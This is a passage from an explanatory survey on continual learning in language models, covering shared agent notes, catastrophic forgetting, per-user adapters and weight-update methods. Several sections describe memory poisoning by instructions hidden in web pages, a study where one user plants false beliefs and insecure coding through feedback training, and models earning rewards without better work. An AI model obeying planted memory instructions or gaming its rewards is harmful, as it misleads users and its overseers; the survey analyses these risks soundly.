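| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Reads Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reads Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

The gains grew as the store filled. With instruction, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth, while its baseline stayed flat. Sonnet went from 26 to 48. The researchers did not run Sonnet in the experience condition because of cost.

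Corrections were much more useful than a verdict of right or wrong. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved in the baseline, it solved 22 at least once with instruction and 5 with experience alone. This fits Monday's case, where the user complained and also supplied the right command. But the lessons from corrections didn't always last. After solving a task in one round, Mistral Large solved it again in the next 65% of the time with instruction, compared with 88% with experience. Sonnet's rate with instruction was 83%.

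For the two transfer rows in the table, the researchers froze the notes each model had accumulated with instruction and gave them to the other. Both models improved on their baselines, and Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes (28.9%) than it had while building its own (17.0%). Part of that difference comes from timing, because the 17.0% includes the first round, when Mistral's store started empty, while Sonnet's notes were complete from the beginning. In its fourth round, Mistral solved 24% of the tasks with its own notes, which is much closer to 28.9%.

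On 49 tasks, Mistral Large failed every baseline attempt, but Sonnet had succeeded at least once while writing its notes. With those notes, Mistral succeeded on about 31% of its attempts at these tasks. The rate was similar when Sonnet used Mistral's notes, though only seven tasks qualified. So a note that had helped one model was often useful to another, but most attempts still failed. In those attempts, the agent may not have searched at the right moment, found the right note, recognised that it applied, or carried out the steps correctly.

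Each model was given the same tasks four times, so the notes could have served as an answer key. According to the paper, however, the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and the agent had to recognise the situation from the conversation, without any label for the task. That makes the notes more than a list of stored answers, but the experiment did not measure whether they help with new kinds of tasks.

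The first round gives some indirect evidence that the lessons from one task did little for the next. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the others, yet first-round results were about the same with memory as without. The paper attributes this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. Each condition was also run only once, and all the feedback was correct, which is rarely true of feedback from real customers.

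In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between agents on a wider range of material. They work at the University of Rochester, MIT and a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and have no connection to The Memory Company. Their agents answer questions involving both text and images. One small model refines the notes for each question and determines whether to include parts of an image. Another sorts the lessons into a tree, with general rules above particular cases, and finds the relevant ones for new problems. The problem-solving agents' weights never change.

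Across eleven benchmarks, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points over having no memory. The researchers also let a second agent system, with different software around its model, add its experience to the shared memory. The original system's average then rose by 2.6 points, though the project page of Zeng and colleagues lists the gain as 2.1 to 3.2. So copies, and even quite different systems, can benefit from each other's experience without changes to their weights. These gains are far smaller than those at the imaginary bank, probably because the bank's tasks came back and depended on rules the models couldn't have known, which is where a note helps most.

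### How good a substitute for shared weights?

For a rare lesson, a shared note can work better than an averaged gradient, because one correction is enough to write a complete note, however many other copies there are. A note can also include the condition under which it applies, such as a library version, so conflicting lessons don't have to be averaged together. Copies don't have to start from the same weights, or even be the same model, to share notes.

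People can also read notes, so mistakes in them are easier to fix than mistakes in the weights. Managed Agents keeps every earlier version of a note and a record of which session changed it, so a developer can trace a bad change and restore the previous text. Deleting a fact takes more care in a consumer product such as ChatGPT, where the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it came up, because either can remain after the other is deleted.

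Errors spread as easily as good advice. Lorica describes an agent that kept going to the wrong place because of one incorrect note, until a later review caught the mistake. In *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, Kerner (2026) points out that a wrong fact in an agent memory used by one person makes that person repeat an explanation, while a wrong fact in a shared memory affects the whole team. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page. If an agent reads the page and copies the instructions into a shared store, later sessions will treat them as trusted memory. Anthropic advises developers to make a store read-only wherever agents don't need to change it, but agents with read-only access can't contribute what they learn.

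Agents that write to the same place can also destroy each other's work. In a contract analysis that Lorica describes, several agents updated one table at the same time, and only 41 of 57 required facts survived. When the memory had a separate page for each contract, all 57 survived. Managed Agents has an optional check that rejects an edit if another session has changed the note since the agent read it. Adding gradients from a thousand copies needs no such precautions, because addition gives the same result in any order.

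*Learning on the Job* cites *MemCollab* (Chang et al., 2026), which found that a model sometimes did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes mixed knowledge of the task with habits that suited only the model that wrote them. The two models at the imaginary bank avoided this problem, perhaps because the strict format of the rules left little room for such habits.

A harder limit is that a note can contain only what someone can write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone through written instructions that each student leaves for the next. Program code extends what text can carry. *Learning on the Job* surveys several systems that store skills, which are documented procedures or working programs that an agent can load when a task needs them. Voyager, for example, builds a library of programs for acting in a simulated world,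 and Trace2Skill condenses many records of past attempts into a single document. A tested program for converting a file works equally well for every copy that runs it, but a feel for which of two legal arguments a particular judge will find persuasive is much harder to write down.

Deployed copies that share notes therefore teach each other through language, the slow method that Hinton says digital copies avoid. They have large advantages over people, since they read a long document in seconds and a new copy can start with the whole collection of notes. But they are more like employees who consult the same handbook than like Hinton's agents, which all have the skill as soon as one update reaches them.

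The handbook also usually belongs to one organisation. A company could technically give all its customers' copies the same handbook, but one customer's private details might then turn up in another's session, and anyone able to plant a false note could mislead every user. Separate handbooks avoid this, but they also divide millions of copies into many small groups that don't share notes with each other.

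### Could better notes be enough?

Even so, notes may be enough for most purposes if models get better at writing and using them, without any breakthrough in updating weights. The argument is that most of what an employee learns on the job is specific to that job, such as who approves what, which format the client likes, and where the test data is. After finishing a task, a model could write a few short notes to keep permanently in its context and put everything else in detailed documents to open when needed.

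As a made-up but reasonable example, suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it moves most of the detail into documents and adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that takes 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, shorten them, and perhaps hold more of them in a longer window. The new model gets any general improvement in ability from its training and its knowledge of the job from the notes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about programming, where a model can read the existing code at the start of a task.

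Developers could also train models to keep better notes. In one proposal, a model writes notes after a task, and fresh copies receive them before attempting the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. Developers then reward the model according to how well the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks teach the model when to ignore a note. The proposal is only a sketch, but there are signs that note-taking skill improves. Lorica reports that in Anthropic's experiments, stronger models often managed their memory better with broad goals than with detailed rules, while more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641.

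The argument is persuasive for facts, preferences and procedures, which probably make up a large share of what users have to repeat to their assistants today. But the arithmetic only covers how many notes fit, and the experiments suggest that space is seldom the problem. The system that found the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions had that rule in its store every time, and the models at the bank failed on most of their attempts even where a useful note existed. Better models may fix much of this. Notes also use computation and memory, because a model has to process them in every session. At the 328 kilobytes per token of Llama 3 70B, half a million tokens of notes would take up 164 gigabytes, although sessions that begin with identical notes can share the stored results.

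The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that improvements in general ability can wait for the next model. A person who spends a year on difficult cases usually gets better at cases that no handbook covers. A frozen model with a year of notes reasons about an unfamiliar case no better than it did on its first day, unless the notes happen to contain something relevant. Lorica also expects external memory to remain easier to inspect and correct, but thinks that updating the weights may do more to build general skills. That difference hardly matters to a company that wants an assistant to remember its formatting rules. It matters much more for work such as research, where the useful lessons are often about how to approach a problem nobody has seen before. To improve at such work between releases, a model would have to change its weights while in use.

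## Why is it hard to update a model's weights while it is in use?

A developer could mathematically run a training step after every conversation, but a step that teaches a model one thing can damage something else it has learned, and most conversations don't make clear what the model should learn. The cost of running many versions of a model and the way companies approve software for use are also obstacles.

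### New lessons can damage old ones

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on addition problems involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then on problems involving two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits them with identifying and naming this problem, catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that it happens because training on a second task changes weights that were important for the first.

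A model with two weights and the prediction *w*·*x* shows the effect. Its weights are (1, 0), and it has been trained to output 1 for the input (1, 0). It is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 1). It predicts 1 for this input, so the gradient is (1, 1), and one step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The model now correctly outputs 0 for (1, 1), but its output for (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

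| | Weights | Old lesson (target 1) | New lesson (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One step on the new lesson | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| One round of rehearsal | (0.625, −0.625) | 0.625 | 0 |
| Ten rounds of rehearsal | (0.97, −0.97) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Where rehearsal leads | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Some weights satisfy both lessons, and training can find them through rehearsal, which means training on old material alongside the new. Each round in the table is one step on the old lesson followed by one on the new. Rehearsal only works if a single set of weights can satisfy every lesson. If a third lesson required the input (0, 1) to give 1, the second weight would have to be both 1 and −1.

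The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg described the general problem in the 1980s as the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it has already learned, and increasing one often reduces the other.

Large language models forget too, sometimes in ways that common tests don't detect. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material, and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the largest model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16%. Google's Gemma models became more likely to refuse requests, so they complied with incomplete ones 55% less often. Larger models did not consistently forget less.

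Thede and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings, though, and the results depend heavily on those settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. A run with large steps did only 1 point better on the new task than a run with smaller steps and smaller batches, but it lost 9 more points on older abilities. The trade-off was much worse for American bar exam questions. Ordinary fine-tuning could gain 23 points on them while losing 10 points on older abilities, but it gained only 7 points if the researchers limited that loss to 3.

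Other studies found less forgetting. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting in medical models on German tests of general ability, and several models improved slightly. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. Even by this stricter measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate.

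A careful developer can therefore often keep the amount of forgetting small. This is harder in a model that learns while in use, because the material changes every day and nobody has time to try 21 combinations of settings for each task, as Joshi and colleagues did for ordinary fine-tuning. They also looked for a warning sign during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones, so they could detect the damage only by testing the old abilities.

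Rehearsal, which mixes some earlier material into each new round of training, greatly reduces forgetting but can make a model worse at learning new material. Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) taught a model one set of facts after another. After five further sets, it retained 19% of what it had learned from the first without rehearsal and 85% with it. In a run with a larger model, rehearsal preserved at least 94% of every earlier task, but the model's recall of newly taught material fell from 76% to 38% over six tasks.

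The developer may also have deleted the old material or never had it. A language model can instead generate text that resembles its training data and rehearse on that. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated forgetting this way in small models that had spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. When a model of the same size had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, any improvement in one language made it worse at the other. Developers often train small models on huge amounts of text because small models are cheaper to run, so these models may be among the hardest to update.

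### Most sessions don't show what went well

Even a model that never forgot anything would need a way to select which experiences to learn from. In a reply to an essay by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. He thinks this works worse for AI systems because they have poor sample efficiency, meaning they learn less from each experience, and because they lack robust self-verification, the ability to judge their own work correctly even when training rewards whatever passes that judgement.

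Small errors in an agent's judgement of its own work matter most on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10 tasks out of 100, recognises all its successes, and mistakes a tenth of its failures for successes. It will accept 10 good attempts and 9 bad ones, so nearly half the attempts it learns from are failures. Training on them makes the same mistakes more common, and the agent continues to accept them. Cursor's developers have had to deal with a related problem, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing better work.

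*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this process over simulated periods of up to a year. Models with at most 1.7 billion weights worked on shopping or customer service tasks by day, and each night the software trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Models that judged their own work improved for a while and then got worse. For others, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated users' reactions. One version of this judge misclassified users' polite ways of giving up as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failed attempts in the training data was associated with much worse results (rank correlation −0.81).

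In the customer service tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. About 80% of the lessons from these tasks came from failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the agent. A larger model would probably interpret reactions better than these small ones did, but no model can learn from a customer's reply whether an attempt succeeded if the customer didn't know.

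Feedback from real users is only partly useful for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that complaints were common and praise was rare in the conversations studied, and that some of the praise was for helping with harmful requests. Training on what users had complained about improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals from users of Meta's AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp were noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

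Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than its reputation suggests. When they asked a large model to improve answers from real conversations, it fixed the problem 89% of the time with the user's complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. But when only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are approximate, because another AI judge determined which answers were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations. The result is still plausible, because a complaint is most valuable when it contains something the model couldn't work out alone, which is also when the model is least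 able to confirm that the user is right.

Low sample efficiency would be a problem even if every verdict were correct. Suppose an agent works for two hours, takes 500 steps and learns at the end that it failed. That verdict is at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which step caused the failure. A person would usually think back and make a good guess about which one did. Developers make up for this by having models attempt the same kind of task many thousands of times, but a real negotiation with a supplier happens only once. In *the next paradigm*, Patel argues that models struggle to improve in any field where developers can't build repeatable tasks.

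A model learning in use would also have to learn each new thing with little computing time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes updates with very few training steps as important but underexplored. Reusing old examples helps with this problem as well as with forgetting. Fallah (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that reuse was critical for learning enough from each example in a system that updated its weights continually.

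Both of Greenblatt's deficits are scientific problems, but he regards them as matters of degree and thinks AI systems are improving at both. The difficulty also depends partly on the task. A program can test code automatically, and a product can prompt users to say clearly whether an answer was right or to correct it. Monday's user supplied the right command, which a model could check by running it. But few people who ask for advice on a difficult letter report how the recipient took it.

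### Separate weights for every user

If each user's copy learned separately, an operator would have to store and run a different set of weights for each user. The obstacle is mainly economic. To produce one token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chips can read the weights once for the whole group.

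Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A thousand personal versions would take up 140 terabytes, and the chips would have to read 140 gigabytes separately for each user. Updating a version takes more memory than storing it. A standard training method keeps about 16 bytes of data per weight, so updating all the weights in one version takes about 1.1 terabytes, not counting intermediate results.

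Adapters remove most of this cost. LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then calculates

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

The software can compute *Wx* for all users together and add each user's own correction *B*(*Ax*) afterwards. One typical matrix in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain

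16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights

That is 1/256 as many. Adapters of this kind on all the main matrices in the model's 80 layers total about 207 million weights, or 414 megabytes.

| | One user | A thousand users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full weights | 140 gigabytes | 140 terabytes |
| Shared weights plus adapters | 140 gigabytes + 0.4 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes + 414 gigabytes |

This model uses 328 kilobytes of memory per token of context, so 1,260 tokens, about two pages of text, take as much memory as the whole adapter. A personal adapter therefore takes little memory compared with a long set of notes. Operators can also load adapters while the model is running, as Kongsilp's system did every morning.

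Users with different adapters still generally can't share stored results for the same text, because their weights produce different intermediate numbers from it. When a developer releases a new base model, the developer or its customers have to retrain the adapters. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that operators also have to send each request to the right version, update thousands of versions without interrupting service, and restore old ones when something breaks. Baseten runs AI models for other businesses, so it would benefit from a future with many specialised models.

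Adapters don't avoid the stability–plasticity trade-off either. When Thede and colleagues gave their adapters more weights, the models learned more of the legal material and forgot more of everything else. Baseten argues that general models have the most difficulty because they have the most to lose, whereas a model that handles only insurance claims can forget a lot without affecting its users.

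### Private data and planted lies

Putting everyone's lessons into one shared set of weights avoids the need for separate versions, but it also applies those lessons to people for whom they may be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints by whether they should apply to every future user who asked the same question. The model put only 48% in that group. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that correction suits them but not most other people who ask.

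Confidential lessons are as much of a problem for shared weights as for shared notes, because language models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. Developers can filter out private details before training, as Nie and colleagues describe doing at Meta, or leave out business customers' data altogether, as OpenAI does by default. Privacy rules and limits on how long companies may keep data further restrict what developers can train on, as *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) points out. Better filters would solve only part of the problem, because customers also have to trust the developer and the law has to allow the use.

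Shared learning also gives hostile users a way to affect everyone else. The best-known precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users provoked it into posting racist abuse. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user of a system that trains on feedback can lastingly change the model for everyone, including by giving it false beliefs and making it write insecure code.

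Developers can't rely on tests for forgetting to catch lies that a model learns while in use. Some continual-learning methods choose what to store by how much a text surprises the model, but a lie can be just as surprising as a genuine discovery. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) added a check that an update hadn't damaged unrelated knowledge. In experiments with three models, the check slowed learning but didn't filter out the lies, because learning a false claim about one fact barely affects the model's other knowledge.

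Checking each claim against evidence is more promising, though it takes longer and requires evidence that the attacker can't also fake. Monday's correction is easy to verify because the library's maker publishes a list of removed commands, but a claim about a small company's finances may have no independent source. Separate adapters for each customer would keep leaked data and false claims from spreading to other customers, but would also prevent customers from benefiting from each other's experience.

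### Every update needs new tests

Before companies that depend on a model put it to work, they may run benchmarks, have experts try to make it misbehave, check that it works with their other software, and get approval from an outside body. The results apply only to the exact weights tested, so changing the weights means repeating much of this work. Liu, Lu and colleagues say that "loss of certification", rather than GPU time, is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment.

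They may overstate how general this is. A hospital that needs outside approval for its software has much more to lose from an unexpected change than someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays. But informal users can also suffer when a model changes without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular risks revealed losses that did not show in overall scores. They propose that companies block each update until it passes tests of the behaviour those companies depend on.

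Such tests require a lot of computation if models learn every day. The suite that Thede and colleagues used has about 19,300 test items. If an operator had a thousand customers, each with an adapter that changed every night, running the suite once on each new version would take more than 19 million answers a night. Smaller suites can help. For a given training method, Joshi and colleagues could choose the same settings using three of their nine groups of tests as they could using all nine, although that doesn't prove that the three would catch every kind of damage.

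Part of the problem is scientific. In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the speaker warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model, which also matters for public safety. The rest is institutional. According to *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, commercial updates require testing for lost abilities, gradual release and the option of returning to an earlier version. Without good records, a company may not be able to tell who changed a model, when, or with what effect.

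Liu, Lu and colleagues designed their method to make updates easier to undo. Developers often release weights in rounded form. If a file lists a weight as 2.4, for example, any value between 2.35 and 2.45 rounds to 2.4. The method keeps each change within that range, so rounding the updated weights restores the original file. An operator can also cancel an update by subtracting it. Operators can therefore return to a tested version, but that doesn't make its test results valid for the updated one, and the researchers don't claim it does. After six tasks, their larger model scored about 14 points lower on a test of everyday reasoning.

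Saving up lessons reduces the amount of testing much more. A developer that updates one shared set of weights once a month has one version to approve, instead of about thirty with daily updates, and has time to filter the data, rehearse old material and choose the settings carefully. But a correction from Monday's user could then take up to a month to reach anyone else, or longer if the tests went badly.

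## How well do methods that write new experience into the weights work?

Researchers can write new facts and narrow skills into a model's weights with much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning causes. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 27 billion weights that learned short sequences of prepared lessons. Some methods add parts to the network that keep changing as it reads, some limit each update to a few weights, and some train the model on its own attempts. In one recent experiment, a model edited its own weights without any training.

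### Networks that change as they read

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a memory between a model's context window and its fixed weights. It is a small neural network inside the larger one, and its weights change while the model reads. The model turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the memory has to produce the value when it receives the key. The error on this task gives a gradient, which the researchers call surprise because it is large when new text differs from what the memory has stored. The memory's weights *M* then change as follows:

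*S*(*t*) = *η* · *S*(*t*−1) − *θ* · ∇ℓ(*M*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*))

*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t*−1) + *S*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the new piece of text, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, and *θ* sets how strongly new surprise counts. The term with *η* carries over some of the earlier surprise, so the memory also stores text that comes just after a surprising passage. Another term, omitted here, lets old content fade.

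Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0 and should output 1 for the input 1. The error is the squared difference, *θ* is 0.25, and nothing carries over. At the first encounter, the gradient is −2 and the weight moves to 0.5. At the second, the gradient is −1 and the weight moves to 0.75, so the memory changes less as the text becomes familiar.

Behrouz then led a more ambitious Google project, *Nested Learning* (2025), which updates different blocks of a network on different schedules. A block with a 512-token interval adds up its gradients over those tokens and then updates its weights once, while slower blocks update only after thousands of tokens. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it. The project's model, HOPE, combines these blocks with a version of the Titans memory that also adjusts how it learns.

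With 1.3 billion weights, HOPE averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a standard model of the same size. Those scores show that HOPE is a capable language model, but they don't measure continual learning. In a more relevant test, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in their context. The ordinary model lost most of the benefit when it learned both in sequence. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had done with each language separately. Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights, converted to the new design, also beat several older continual-learning methods at sorting text into categories that arrived in stages.

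Storing text in weights compresses it and loses details. In a test of retrieving one of many labelled items from a 16,000-token text, HOPE scored 14.8% and a standard model scored 61.4%. A variant of HOPE that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so developers would probably use memory stored in weights alongside attention rather than in place of it.

It is also unclear how long the lessons would last. *Nested Learning* classifies this kind of memorising as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge disappears once the context is gone. Slower blocks could carry a lesson from one session to the next, but someone would have to save the changed weights and decide which users get them. The paper also states that its methods do not solve catastrophic forgetting in general, since a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room for new knowledge.

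The independent evidence on Titans is mixed. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version for *Titans Revisited*. The memory clearly helped when the model had to read text in short pieces. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from news articles, 50 rounds of training changed accuracy by less than a thousandth. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Their version was too small to settle how Titans behaves at scale, but the result suggests that adding a changing memory to a fixed model isn't enough to make it learn.

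### Changing only a few weights

In a standard network, nearly all the weights take part in every answer, so a change made for one fact can affect everything else. Adapters limit the number of weights that change, but those weights still act on every input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a network in which one layer is a table with a million slots. The network looks up only 128 of them for each token, so changing a slot affects only text that uses it.

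The remaining problem is to choose the slots. Some serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would do wide damage. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by how much the new text uses it and how rarely ordinary text does:

score = (slot's share of all lookups in the new batch) × log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

*N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and *n* is how many of them use the slot. A slot that receives 5% of the lookups in the new batch and appears in 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.05 × log(1001/10), or about 0.23. A slot that receives 10% of the lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores 0.10 × log(1), which is zero. The method changes only the slots with the highest scores.

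The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with the sparse method changing 500 slots at each step. The model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA adapters, and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned at least as many of the new facts. The researchers had searched for good settings for all three methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In a second test, which used Wikipedia passages, the sparse method again learned the new material as well as the others did and forgot much less.

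This is strong evidence that forgetting depends heavily on which weights an update changes. But it covers only factual questions, and each fact came in dozens of paraphrases because a single sentence gives the model too little to learn from. The original method also needs a model built with the special layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning, in comparison, badly damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

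Even when forgetting is under control, a model recalls fewer facts if it learns them in sequence than if it learns them all at once. Liu, Lu and colleagues measured this gap with a method that keeps every change within a weight's rounding range. A model trained on 3,000 facts all at once recalled 61% of them. When it received the same facts in successive batches, it recalled 31% with rehearsal and about 12% without.

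The same researchers tried teaching models the interfaces of unfamiliar software libraries, which is close to what Monday's user wanted. After the update, the models chose the correct parameter name about three times as often as they would have by chance. It is still an open question whether that is enough for them to write working programs with those libraries.

### Training on the model's own attempts

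Self-distillation moves a lesson from the context into the weights. The model answers a question with some helpful text in its context, such as a demonstration or a correction, and then answers again without it. Training changes the weights so that the unaided answer becomes more like the aided one. A common measure of the difference between them is

*D* = Σ *p* · log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability of each possible answer with the helpful text, *q* is its probability without it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose that without Monday's correction the model gives the removed command a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and with the correction it gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Then *D* is about 2.2, and training reduces it towards zero. On a question where the correction makes no difference, *p* and *q* are equal, so *D* is already zero and calls for no change.

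Online reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. In a popular version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If the grader wrongly passes a third attempt, the update reinforces that failure as strongly as it reinforces the two real successes.

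Both approaches start from answers the model can already produce, so they tend to change the model less than imitating someone else's text would. But GRPO doesn't suit most deployed agents, because a real customer conversation can't run eight times from the same starting point. Fallah therefore built CLaaS (continual learning as a service) around methods that can learn from a single attempt. The system stores each attempt with its reward. A separate chip trains an adapter on random samples from this store and loads it into the running model.

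In the test, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model adapted its attacks as the defence improved. The 100 scenarios came in five groups of 20. CLaaS compared three ways of updating the adapter with placing examples from earlier scenarios in the model's context.

| Method | Success on later groups, before training on them | Forgetting of earlier groups, in points | Final success on all groups |
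|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Self-distillation did best by a wide margin, probably because it could use written feedback as well as a score. The most informative figure is 61.2%, since the final 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on. With REINFORCE++, reusing old attempts improved results when the system kept each attempt for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when it kept them for 50. By then, the model no longer behaved like the version that had produced the attempts.

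The task was very narrow. All 100 scenarios came from one category of one benchmark, and a program could check whether the model had followed the rules. Forgetting meant doing worse on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the figures don't show whether the model got worse in other areas. The in-context method was also a weak baseline, since it ended up slightly below a model that hadn't learned at all.

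### Eight methods on the same tests

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, because each uses its own tasks. The eight-method comparison in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* avoids this problem by using the same sequences of lessons for all of them, mostly on Qwen3-8B:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and revise the model's instructions or a written playbook.
- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and SDFT adds a pull towards the model's earlier behaviour.
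- GRPO and SDPO train on the model's own attempts.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress text into a small trained component or into temporary weight changes.

One sequence covered software tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance during that stage and lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three fields. The compression methods learned little, as expected for In-place TTT, which resets after every input.

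Another sequence tested whether models could replace outdated facts. Models were trained on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and were also tested on facts that had not changed. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on the unchanged ones. SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights, gaining an average of 1.6 points on changed facts, and 6.2 at its best stage, without getting worse on unchanged ones.

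These results depend heavily on the quality of the data. Many of the apparent changes on Wikipedia were only reformatting or reordered lists. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) kept a small lead, shared with SDPO. Both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Each stage had only about 16 update steps and one pass through the examples, whereas Lin and colleagues gave their model dozens of versions of each fact. A longer run might rank the methods differently.

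In the noisiest test, models read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained on each year from 2015 to 2020 in turn. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because sensible predictions often went unrewarded while poor ones were often rewarded. The prompt methods also failed on future years. SDFT scored about 62% on future years, but each year had only 50 test reports, so a single year's score has a standard error of about 7 points.

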